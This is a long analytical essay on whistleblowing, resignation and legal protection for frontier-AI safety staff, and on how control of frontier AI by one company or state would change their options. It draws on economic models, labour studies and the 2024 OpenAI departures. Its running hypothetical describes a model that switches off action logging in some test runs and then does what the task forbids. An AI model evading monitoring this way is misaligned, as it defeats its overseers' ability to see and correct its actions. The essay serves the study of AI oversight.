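# Whistleblowing and exit for safety staff when one actor controls frontier AI

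## What can safety staff do with a concern, and what is single-actor control?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build it, and they employ people to study, test or manage its dangers. These safety staff see things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models, bad test results, and managers' reasons for going ahead anyway. Staff who conclude that their employer is acting dangerously can object inside the company, leave, or tell someone outside. Since 2024, a number of them have done each of these, some very publicly.

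They did so in an industry where several companies compete for the same people. Some plans for governing AI would end that competition by merging the companies, and rising costs or one company's technical lead could end it without any plan. The result would be single-actor control, in which only one company or state body builds frontier AI. Nobody has worked under it yet, so we can only infer what would happen to a worried employee's options, starting from how those options work now.

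### The choices open to one employee

In a hypothetical case, Ruth tests models for a frontier developer before release. She gives a new model a long programming task and tells it that the system logs every action. In 9 of 200 runs, the model switches off the logging and then does something the task forbids. Ruth thinks the model would evade monitoring in ordinary use too. Her managers see the same results and disagree. They say that the task was contrived, that the rate is under 5 percent, and that the release date won't change. They could be right. An employee's alarm is evidence of danger, but someone still has to judge how strong that evidence is.

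Ruth's obvious first step is to object, in a memo to her manager, then to the head of safety, then to the board. The economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organisation by complaining to it "voice", and contrasted it with "exit", or leaving. Objecting carries little risk compared with the later steps, and it keeps Ruth close to the evidence. But her objection goes first to the people who have already discounted her result. In 2026 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected internally to a deal between Google and the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. Google says it opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in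 autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Turner replies that those commitments bind nobody, and in July he announced his resignation.

Ruth can also refuse to do the work, for instance by declining to sign the safety assessment. Her refusal delays the release until someone else agrees to sign, so its effect depends on how hard she is to replace.

Ruth can also take her table to a regulator or a legislator. This is whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. It exposes her to retaliation, meaning any harm an employer imposes because she spoke, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or blacklisting. Various statutes forbid retaliation, but they differ in whom and what they cover. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), many existing protections centre on violations of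 the law. They may not cover Ruth, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

A public warning, through a journalist, a post or an open letter, reaches more people but may breach her contract. Besides confidentiality terms, she may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of a current or former employer. She may also hold vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units she has already earned, which the company might be able to withhold. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), all current or former employees of frontier companies, complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement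 terms against criticism about risk, and to stop hindering critics' vested economic benefits.

Ruth can also resign. If she does so in silence, the outside world learns nothing and her successor inherits the table. If she resigns in protest and says why, people listen because she is giving up a salary that few other jobs would match. Economists call this a costly signal, which persuades because someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to pay for it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in this way in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before him. The new development, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that key members of staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing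 towards catastrophe. Their support matters because someone who has left can no longer rerun the test.

Ruth might instead make a lateral move, an exit to another developer where she can continue the same frontier work. Neel Nanda, for example, signed the 2024 letter as a current employee of Google DeepMind and a former employee of Anthropic, though people make such moves for many reasons. A lateral move doesn't warn anyone by itself, but the possibility of one improves Ruth's outside option, the best position she could have after losing or leaving her present job. A better outside option supports anything else she tries and gives her employer a reason to listen. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff and critics has worked partly because companies fear that their own people will decide they are the bad guys, which would make talent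 harder to keep and hire.

She can do most of these things together with colleagues. A joint complaint is harder to blame on one person's temperament, and it gives each person some protection. That protection seems incomplete, since thirteen people signed the 2024 letter and all four who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

### Five steps from danger to remedy

Whichever route Ruth takes, a warning has to pass the same five steps. Someone must see the danger, decide to speak, and reach an audience, and that audience must believe the warning and be able to act on it.

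Ruth passed the first step when she ran the test, but she would have failed it if her employer had never given her access to the model. Salary, shares, friendships and fear matter at the second step. At the third, a manager can leave a memo unread, or a confidentiality agreement can stop her from showing anyone her table. At the fourth, a reporter or an official has to judge whether 9 runs in 200 is alarming, and will probably call an expert. At the fifth, a newspaper reader may believe the whole story but be unable to delay a release, which the board could do in an afternoon.

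A warning fails if any one step fails. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warning that reaches a given step has an 80 percent chance of passing it. The chance of passing all five steps is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If the chance at one step falls to 20 percent and the others stay the same, the total falls to about 8 percent. So a reform that makes employees braver achieves little if nobody outside can evaluate what they say.

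The demands in the 2024 letter address only part of this sequence. Hilton and colleagues wanted a verifiably anonymous process through which staff could raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. Anonymity makes it easier for staff to speak, the named recipients give them an audience, and the expertise helps that audience judge the claim. None of this gives the recipients any power over the company, and the signatories wrote that effective government oversight did not exist.

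Coxon's warning got further than most. His post of 9 September went viral, and within days the chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). It is hard to tell from the sequence alone how much he had to do with their change of tone. The American president, who had more power to act than any reader of the post, dismissed the need for a slowdown, so with him at least, the warning stalled at the fifth step.

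### Three forms of single-actor control

Ruth's position under single-actor control would depend on how that control came about, because different routes lead to different kinds of employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on whether to merge Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks). Its appendix discusses three pressures towards a single developer: economies of scale, a leader pulling away from everyone else, and government involvement.

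Economies of scale could lead to a private monopoly if training the best models became so expensive that the market supported only one company. Forethought's researchers doubt that costs would leave only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly. If a monopoly did form, Ruth could not make a lateral move to another frontier developer, but she could still look for work at universities, companies that build less capable models, organisations that evaluate AI, or in other fields. The state would also remain separate from her employer, so a regulator, court or legislature could still hear her case and rule against the company.

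In a government-run project, the employer is the state. A government worried about national security might take over frontier development or merge the existing companies into one organisation, usually called a single project. Companies could also form one by agreement, in which case their staff would be in much the same position as employees of a private monopoly. Forethought's researchers note that a government can involve itself heavily without merging anything, through defence contracts or public-private partnerships. If it did merge everything, Ruth could presumably still leave for a university or an unrelated industry, though secrecy rules would limit what she could say or publish there. The official who receives her complaint and the manager who discounted her result would now serve the same government, but her case could still proceed in a state with independent courts and a working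 legislature. Nor would she necessarily have less legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues observe that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, but that American military personnel and intelligence agency employees come under separate regimes. Her protection would therefore depend a good deal on which agency ran the project.

The runaway leader differs from the other cases because its rivals still exist. They hire and may pay well, but they have fallen so far behind that their staff no longer do comparable work. People usually imagine this happening through automated research, in which each of a developer's AIs improves the next until the developer's lead is large enough to overpower everyone else. Forethought's researchers take this danger seriously and think that outside oversight and forced sharing of models could prevent it. Ruth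 could find a job at one of the rivals within weeks, but she would not find the same work or colleagues who could check her result, because no rival would have a model that could do what hers did.

Outsiders could also find it hard to tell that one company had moved far ahead of its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The estimate rests partly on internal models that the public cannot use, so anyone comparing only released models would find out late if one company had left the others behind. The estimate does not establish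 that Anthropic has done so.

National borders complicate all three forms. Forethought's single project is Western, and Chinese developers are still at work, so it falls short of single-actor control as defined above. The difference might be slight for an American tester, because her government would be unlikely to let her take what she knows to a laboratory in Beijing.

None of this had happened by the end of November 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with other American firms and dozens of Chinese ones also building models. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls it a two-horse race and puts the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.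 A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The lead still changes hands. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook a newer Google model on another index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* adds Meta to the companies ahead of the best Chinese model and puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months. By the narrower counts, Ruth has one or two rivals to move to, and several more if she will settle for a developer some months behind.

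### The argument

The case for worrying about single-actor control on behalf of people like Ruth comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Rival employers lower the cost of dissent.
2. Legal protection lowers the cost of dissent too.
3. Single-actor control can remove both, and where it does, dissent costs more and fewer people will speak.

Ruth's expected loss from speaking is p × (W − O), where W is the value to her of her present job, O is the value of her outside option, and p is the chance that she loses the job if she speaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that her job is worth 100, a rival would offer her something worth 90, and the best job outside frontier AI is worth 40. If p is one half, her expected loss is 5 with a rival in the market and 30 without one. A law that halves p would reduce the 30 to 15, which makes up for part of what the rival provided but still leaves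 her expected loss three times as large as it was with the rival. The formula omits a lot, including lawsuits, lost friends and the strain on her conscience if she keeps quiet.

Single-actor control removes comparable rivals by definition. Whether it also removes legal protection depends on who the actor is and how independent the courts and regulators remain. A private monopoly might leave that protection intact.

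The argument also deals mainly with the decision to speak, one of the five steps. Forethought's researchers identify a loss at a later step, writing that with only one project, fewer actors have the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Today a reporter who receives Ruth's table can ask someone at a competing company whether 9 in 200 is a bad number. Under single-actor control, everyone who works with models of that kind would have the same employer as Ruth.

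## Why would a rival employer make staff more likely to speak?

The argument's first premise, that rival employers make dissent less risky, owes much to Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how firms, organisations and states recover once their performance starts to slip. Economists of the time knew a lot about exit, as when a customer switches brands, but wrote little about voice, as when a customer complains. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman recalled that he had wanted to convince them that voice, an essentially political concept, was useful for analysing economic life.

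Complaining takes time and uses up goodwill, and managers can ignore it. Hirschman thought they would find it harder to ignore someone who could leave. She doesn't have to threaten to leave, as long as everyone involved knows she has somewhere to go. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* also describes cases in which an easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality leave before complaining. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue.

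Ruth, the tester whose model switched off its logging in 9 of 200 runs, can use the prospect of leaving as leverage only if her managers believe she would go. Suppose her job is worth 100 to her while they listen to her, and 75 if they overrule her and release the model on schedule. If a rival offers her a job worth 80, she would rather leave than stay after being overruled. If her best alternative is worth 30, she would stay, and her managers can probably work that out. Suppose also that delaying the release by a month would cost the company 40 and replacing her would cost it 50. The company will agree to the delay if she has the rival's offer and refuse if she doesn't, although her evidence is the same in both cases.

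Those invented figures overstate Ruth's leverage. A month's revenue from a frontier model is likely to be worth far more to a company than one tester, so her leaving matters mainly if she is very hard to replace or if colleagues would follow her. Even support from many colleagues may not be enough. More than 250 colleagues backed Alex Turner's petition at Google, and he ended up announcing his resignation.

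### A model of Ruth's decision

Rivals also cushion Ruth's fall if she speaks and loses her job. Her expected loss doesn't settle whether she speaks, since she also cares about what speaking might achieve. Let p now stand for the chance that speaking works and B for the value to her of its working. With r as the chance that she loses the job, W as the job's value and A as her outside option, she speaks, in this illustration, if

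pB > r(W − A)

The left side is her expected gain, and the right side is her expected loss. B can include benefits to other people, and for someone in Ruth's position it would mostly be the harm to others that she hopes to prevent.

Suppose p is 0.2 and B is 100, so she expects to gain 20 by speaking. Her job is worth 100 and r is 0.5. If a rival would give her a job worth 80, her expected loss is 0.5 × 20, or 10, and she speaks. If the best job outside frontier AI is worth 30, her expected loss is 0.5 × 70, or 35, and she keeps quiet. A law that halves r to 0.25 cuts that loss to 17.5, just below her expected gain, so she speaks.

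By the same inequality, she will speak only if her outside option is worth more than W − pB/r, which is 60 without the law and 20 with it. The law also helps her most when her outside option is poor. It saves her 17.5 when that option is worth 30, but only 5 when a rival's offer is worth 80. A legislature looking at a competitive industry might therefore correctly conclude that a protection law did very little, yet regret not having one if the competition disappeared.

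In this example the law makes up for the missing rival, but only narrowly. The calculation held p at 0.2 in both cases, but Hirschman's account gives a reason to think p would fall without a rival, since managers have less reason to listen to someone who can't leave. If p drops to 0.15, Ruth expects to gain only 15 by speaking, which is less than the 17.5 she expects to lose even with the law, so she stays silent.

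Even if a rival exists, it may refuse to hire Ruth because she reported a previous employer. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a law review article, notes that American statutes against age and disability discrimination protect job applicants, but the best-known federal whistleblower statutes don't. A rival that rejects her for this reason may therefore not be liable under those whistleblower statutes. Suppose there is an even chance that this happens, leaving her with the job worth 30. Before she speaks, her outside option is then worth 55 and her expected loss is 22.5. That is more than the 20 she hopes to gain, so she keeps quiet even though the industry looks competitive from outside.

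One objection to this argument is that an employer with no rivals can pay less, because its staff can't go to a competitor for more. Ruth is deterred by the gap between the value of her job (W) and that of her alternatives (A), and losing the rivals could narrow that gap by lowering W. If W falls from 100 to 60 and A stays at 30, her expected loss drops from 35 to 15, and she speaks even without the law. But a sole developer that feared leaks would have a reason to keep pay high. Part of W also has nothing to do with pay, since many safety staff want to be near the most capable models, and only the sole developer would have them.

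The model also doesn't explain well why people with extreme beliefs stay quiet. An employee who thinks a release might kill millions should value preventing it so highly that no ordinary loss matters. Yet many who say they hold such beliefs remain silent about particular projects, perhaps because they think speaking out has almost no chance of working, expect a colleague to speak, or doubt their own reading of the evidence. Better outside options would do little for people who stay silent for these reasons.

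### Resignation as evidence

A resignation in protest gives outsiders some evidence when they can't see Ruth's table. They can compare how often people leave dangerous projects with how often they leave safe ones. The rate for safe projects matters because people also resign for other reasons, such as better pay, boredom or a new city.

In a hypothetical industry with plenty of comparable jobs, there are 1,000 projects with one tester each, and an outsider thinks 200 of the projects are unsafe. In a given year, 30 percent of the testers on unsafe projects resign, as do 15 percent of those on safe ones. That makes 60 resignations from unsafe projects and 120 from safe ones. If the outsider hears only that a tester has resigned, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the tester's project is unsafe from 20 percent to 33 percent (60 in 180).

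If comparable jobs are instead scarce and the rates fall to 5 percent and 0.5 percent, ten testers leave unsafe projects and four leave safe ones. A resignation now raises the chance that a project is unsafe to 10 in 14, or 71 percent. Few people give up a job they can't replace for a minor reason such as a shorter commute, so those who leave are more likely to have seen a safety problem. But outsiders hear of only 14 resignations instead of 180, and 190 of the 200 unsafe projects keep their tester.

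The effect on silence is easier to see with a team of ten, each of whom decides independently.

| | Plentiful jobs | Scarce jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given tester resigns if the project is unsafe | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that a given tester resigns if it is safe | 15% | 0.5% |
| Chance of danger after one tester resigns | 33% | 71% |
| Chance of danger after one tester stays | 17% | 19% |
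| Chance that at least one of ten resigns if the project is unsafe | 97% | 40% |
| Chance of danger if all ten stay | 3% | 14% |

When jobs are plentiful and no one leaves a team, outsiders have good reason to think its project is safe, because an unsafe project would almost certainly have lost someone. The lack of departures is much weaker evidence when jobs are scarce. In both cases, colleagues see the same results and talk to each other, so ten of them staying is weaker evidence than ten independent decisions to stay.

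A scarcity of other employers makes a resignation stronger evidence only if it deters people without evidence more than people with it. It might instead leave only the independently wealthy or unusually stubborn free to quit, and they might leave safe projects nearly as often as unsafe ones. If resignation rates were 5 percent on unsafe projects and 4 percent on safe ones, a resignation would raise the estimated chance that a project is unsafe from 20 percent to just 24 percent. A resignation that involves great sacrifice is also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy, since Ruth could give up everything over a result that turns out to be an artefact of her test.

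How much the public learns from a resignation also depends on what people already knew. Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay on Hirschman's book at fifty, opens with James Mattis, who resigned after two years as Donald Trump's defense secretary. His disagreements with the president's foreign policy were already well known, so his resignation mainly showed the public how much they mattered to him.

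### What happens when losing a job hurts less

Nobody has measured Ruth's p or r. Researchers in economics and accounting have tested part of the model on other workers by finding events that made job loss more or less painful and looking at who complained.

Unemployment benefits are useful for studying this because an increase gives workers more to fall back on without changing their workplace. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in benefits to study employees' safety complaints about particular facilities. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints. The increases also led to more violations being found and more penalties, which suggests that at least some of the added complaints were valid. Such complaints matter for enforcement because employees trigger more than half of the inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace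 safety regulator, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effect mostly in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where they expected more retaliation. The model predicts the same pattern, since an extra unit of outside option lowers the expected loss by r and so helps workers more when their employers are more likely to punish them. A sceptic could still object that other things about work may be changing at the times when states raise benefits.

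The most detailed test comes from *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022). In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers reports being sexually harassed at work each year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. A worker who files is unlikely to stay anonymous, because the agency notifies the employer within ten days. In over 43 percent of harassment charges, the worker says the employer fired her in retaliation. That is close to the r of one half in Ruth's example, although people who have lost their jobs may be more inclined to file.

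Their model resembles Ruth's but takes the outside option apart. A worker who loses her job finds a new one with probability q, at a wage w′, and otherwise lives on unemployment benefit b. Her outside option is therefore

A = q × w′ + (1 − q) × b

A recession lowers q, and a cut in benefits lowers b. Either change means harassment must be worse before she will report it. Dahl and Knepper add that employers notice when workers put up with more harassment. Firms then have less reason to spend money preventing it, and more of it takes place.

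Nobody can count the harassment charges that workers didn't file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of all those filed with the agency from 2000 to 2016. The agency considers a charge to have merit if the employer settles, the worker withdraws it in return for benefits, or investigators find reasonable cause. If workers become more reluctant to report, they should stop filing the weaker cases first, and the share of charges with merit should rise.

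The share of charges with merit rose in recessions, though not by much. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised it by between 0.5 and about 1 percent of its usual level of 27 percent. By the larger estimate, the rise in unemployment during the Great Recession, from 4.5 to 10 percent, added about 1.5 percentage points to the share.

A policy change in North Carolina had a much bigger effect. In July 2013 the state, whose unemployment fund was close to insolvency, cut its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. It also made benefits harder to get. The most a worker could collect from the state's regular programme fell from about $14,000 to about $7,000. Dahl and Knepper compared the state with other Southern states that had left their benefits alone. The share of charges with merit had moved together in the two groups before the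 cut. Afterwards, North Carolina's share rose by 7 percentage points relative to the other states, from a base of 21 percent, and the increase lasted for the three years they followed. Compared with a weighted mixture of states that matched North Carolina's labour market, the rise was more than 8 points.

They then estimated how many charges were missing. After the reform, North Carolina's workers filed 778 charges, of which 192 had merit. Bringing the share with merit back down by 7 points would have taken another 307 charges if none of them had merit, and more if some did. Using the figure of 307, workers did not file about 28 percent of the charges they otherwise would have.

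The total number of charges in North Carolina, however, barely changed compared with the other states. Dahl and Knepper can explain this if employers who expect silence behave worse, generating new charges that replace the lost ones. But that explanation requires both that workers report less and that employers behave worse, and the data don't show either effect separately. The North Carolina result is also nearly five times the effect of the Great Recession, which seems large for one state's benefit cut. Dahl and Knepper suggest that workers valued the benefits more because unemployment was still 9.1 percent when the cut came. Six other states also cut the duration of benefits by six weeks but left the weekly amount alone, and only Georgia among them showed a clearly similar pattern. When they ran the same comparison for states that had cut nothing, North Carolina's rise was among the largest.

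A third comparison used Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace", which managers cannot see. At the height of the recession, these searches were 150 percent above their January 2004 level, while formal charges barely changed. This is weaker evidence than the charges because people search for a phrase for many reasons, including news stories. Dahl and Knepper published the study in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026.

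The threshold matters most for Ruth. A worker with poor alternatives still reports flagrant cases but not doubtful ones. In Ruth's model, if her outside option is 80, she speaks whenever she expects to gain more than 10. If it is 30, she speaks only when she expects to gain more than 35. In either case, she would presumably report an AI model that killed someone in testing. But she might report nine odd runs in 200, which her managers can explain away, only if her outside option were 80. Early warnings of a new kind of danger are likely to be similarly doubtful.

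None of these studies tested the effect of the number of employers. Equitable Growth, a research organisation that summarised Dahl and Knepper's work, says that a shortage of alternative employers, like high unemployment, sharpens the fear of retaliation. That is a reasonable inference, since either makes a good new job harder to find, but Dahl and Knepper tested only unemployment and unemployment benefits. A closer test would compare staff who are free to join a competitor with staff whose non-compete agreements forbid it for a time. Even that would not reproduce a market with one employer, because staff without such agreements could still move.

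Related work at least supports the idea that people say more when they have less to lose by speaking. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Sockin and colleagues on state laws that limited non-disclosure agreements. After the laws took effect, employees rated their firms lower online, and a larger share of their reviews mentioned bullying or harassment.

### Protection in law and on paper

The argument's second premise was that legal protection also makes dissent less risky. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, a rule known as at-will employment. Over several decades, many states adopted an exception that forbids employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compared injuries as different states adopted this exception.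 It attributes 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the exception.

That is a striking figure for a rule about dismissal, but it measures injuries, so we can't tell from it whether workers spoke up or employers fixed hazards because they expected someone to. The difference hardly matters for preventing harm, but it matters more for Ruth. The exception also covered injured workers who claimed compensation, and some of the benefit may have come from their claims, which nobody files for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

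A company can also promise not to retaliate, even if no law requires it to. NC State (2015) describes an experiment that offered participants nothing for reporting fraud, a percentage of salary, or a percentage of the fraud. Half of each group was also promised protection from retaliation. The promise made people significantly more likely to report, but the money didn't. The promise worked mainly on people who trusted the company.

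In another experiment, by contrast, explicit promises of no retaliation made people less likely to blow the whistle, according to the American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal where the study appeared. The great majority of Fortune 500 companies now make such promises. One possible explanation is that the promises make employees think about retaliation. The result also fits with the role of trust in the NC State experiment, because an employee who already distrusts her managers has little reason to believe their promises.

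If a rival would hire Ruth next week, she doesn't need to rely on her managers for anything. With only their promise not to punish her, she would have to rely on the people she is about to accuse. A law falls somewhere between the two, since she must trust a court or an agency to enforce it and may wait a long time. Dahl and Knepper note that harassment investigations at the federal agency take about ten months on average.

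### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Fraud is closer to Ruth's problem in one way, because the employee who exposes it is usually not its direct victim. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not expose most of them, although it is their job to watch for fraud. According to the 2007 version of the paper, employees exposed 19 percent of the cases, industry regulators 16 percent and the media 14 percent.

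Employees were a leading source at 19 percent, but that share is low given how many of them probably knew something. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consulting firm that reviewed the study, notes that these were the largest frauds of the period, so several people at each company must have known at least part of the story. In 82 percent of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

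The 82 percent figure is based on the whistleblowers' own allegations, and it leaves out people who reported anonymously and may have avoided any consequences. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody discovered. It omits companies where every employee kept quiet and the auditors missed the fraud, so the study can show who speaks when someone does, but not how often everyone stays silent.

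Dyck and colleagues did find that money affected who came forward in cases of fraud against the American government, where whistleblowers can claim a share of what the government recovers. These rewards did not increase frivolous suits. The finding seems to conflict with the NC State experiment, in which payment made no significant difference. The size of the rewards may explain this, since a share of a large recovery can exceed a career's earnings. In the model, a reward adds a personal gain to the left side of the inequality and can outweigh the loss of a good job. Nobody recovers money from a release that might have been dangerous, so Ruth could expect no such reward unless a law created one.

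### How far AI researchers resemble these workers

A cut in unemployment benefits would matter little to a frontier researcher. North Carolina's reform reduced the maximum a worker could collect by about $7,000, which is small compared with pay at a leading developer. In Dahl and Knepper's formula, b, the benefit, hardly affects her, and q, the chance of finding another job, is close to one because of her skills. She mainly risks a lower w′, the quality of her next job. Single-actor control would reduce w′ but leave q about the same, since she could still find well-paid work, but not at the frontier. The benefit studies support the general claim that people are more likely to speak when they have more to fall back on, but they don't measure how strongly someone responds to losing access to frontier work.

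A researcher who has already sold shares worth several million dollars can live without a salary for years, so losing her job threatens her far less than it would threaten a supermarket cashier. That makes it easier for her to speak, but she may also have much more money to come if she stays, which makes it harder. Many safety staff are in this position. A new hire with a mortgage and no shares yet to sell would usually find it harder to go without a salary than a colleague who joined five years ago.

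Immigration status may also discourage researchers from speaking, even if they are well paid. Dahl and Knepper mention a study by Grittner and Johnson of Secure Communities, an American immigration enforcement programme. After it began, Hispanic workers became less willing to file complaints about poor conditions, and injuries then rose. These workers were far from the AI industry, but a researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on her job could also lose that right, as well as her salary, if her employer dismissed her, even if many other developers wanted to hire her.

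Safety staff may also be more willing to speak than the model's figures for ordinary workers imply. Many chose the work because they worry about what AI might do, which should raise B. They are scarce, which should lower r as long as employers need them. But the field is small, and a hiring manager at a rival is likely to know who wrote the open letter. Ruth's managers may also have broken no law, and she may never find out whether she was right, whereas the workers in the fraud and harassment studies could point to a broken law and an agency or court could eventually rule on their claims.

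Frontier developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or share-like units, so a safety researcher who exposes her company may lower the value of her own savings, even if she keeps her job. An employer can increase the possible loss by making those units conditional on silence after she leaves, as OpenAI's exit terms did until 2024.

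## What did the 2024 departures and the right-to-warn letter achieve?

OpenAI's exit terms became public in May 2024, during a series of resignations by its safety staff. Within four months the company had dropped the terms, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers had asked for a right to warn the public, and one of the thirteen had testified before the Senate. By late 2026 the developers had granted some of what the thirteen wanted. These concessions mostly help employees who complain to the company or to a government, and do much less for those who go to outside experts or the press.

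### Who left, and what they said

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 after three years on OpenAI's technical staff. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), from that September, he said he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. In a statement reported by Verma and Tiku in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, he said he had lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly, and that it and others had adopted Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. He had considered leaving before November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, and three safety-minded directors lost their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he wished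 he had left sooner.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike left in mid-May. Together they had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Verma and Tiku note that many critics took both departures as a rebuke to the company's leaders, though in Sutskever's case the critics were guessing. They had some excuse, because under the exit terms an outsider couldn't tell a contented leaver from one who had promised never to complain.

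Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. Kokotajlo did not join another developer, and later set up the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. Saunders did not name a new employer when he testified in September.

More people left over the summer, including John Schulman, another co-founder, who also went to Anthropic. In August, four months after his own departure, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 were left. The estimate is his alone. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "individually giving up". He couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected that many shared his reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record but didn't give another count.

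If Kokotajlo is right, 14 of 30 safety staff left OpenAI in about eight months, which sounds like a lot. Before treating that as evidence of danger, we would want to know how many of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same months, and he gave no figure for them. Several companies wanted to hire these safety staff, so some would have left anyway.

### What a leaver had to sign

Employees who resigned from OpenAI received an off-boarding agreement and had little time to decide whether to sign it. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, saw a copy and described it in an article of 17 May 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

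Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for a leaver's silence, and a leaver who turns it down is no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take back equity its employees had already earned. A rival's job offer does not remove that threat. In the earlier illustration, Ruth spoke because she expected to gain 20 and lose only 10, since she could take a rival's job worth 80. Suppose she also holds vested units worth 30 and sees an even chance that her employer would cancel them if she spoke. Her expected loss rises to 25, so she keeps quiet. For her to speak, the rival would have to pay her for the lost units as well as hire her.

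Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, putting at risk equity that, by his own account, made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly that the agreement existed, which most of his former colleagues could not.

Altman responded the day after Piper's article with a statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling vested equity, and said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over its employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Either way, the provision could silence people even if OpenAI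 never used it, as Ruth's even chance shows.

On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Outsiders could not easily confirm how many people had received this message, because those still bound could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published soon afterwards, compares the problem to secret government warrants. Some companies used to state on their websites that they had never received one, so that readers could infer they had if the statement disappeared. Similarly, a former employee who would not confirm being free to criticise OpenAI might still be bound, and few had publicly confirmed it. In July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former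 staff.

### What the thirteen asked for

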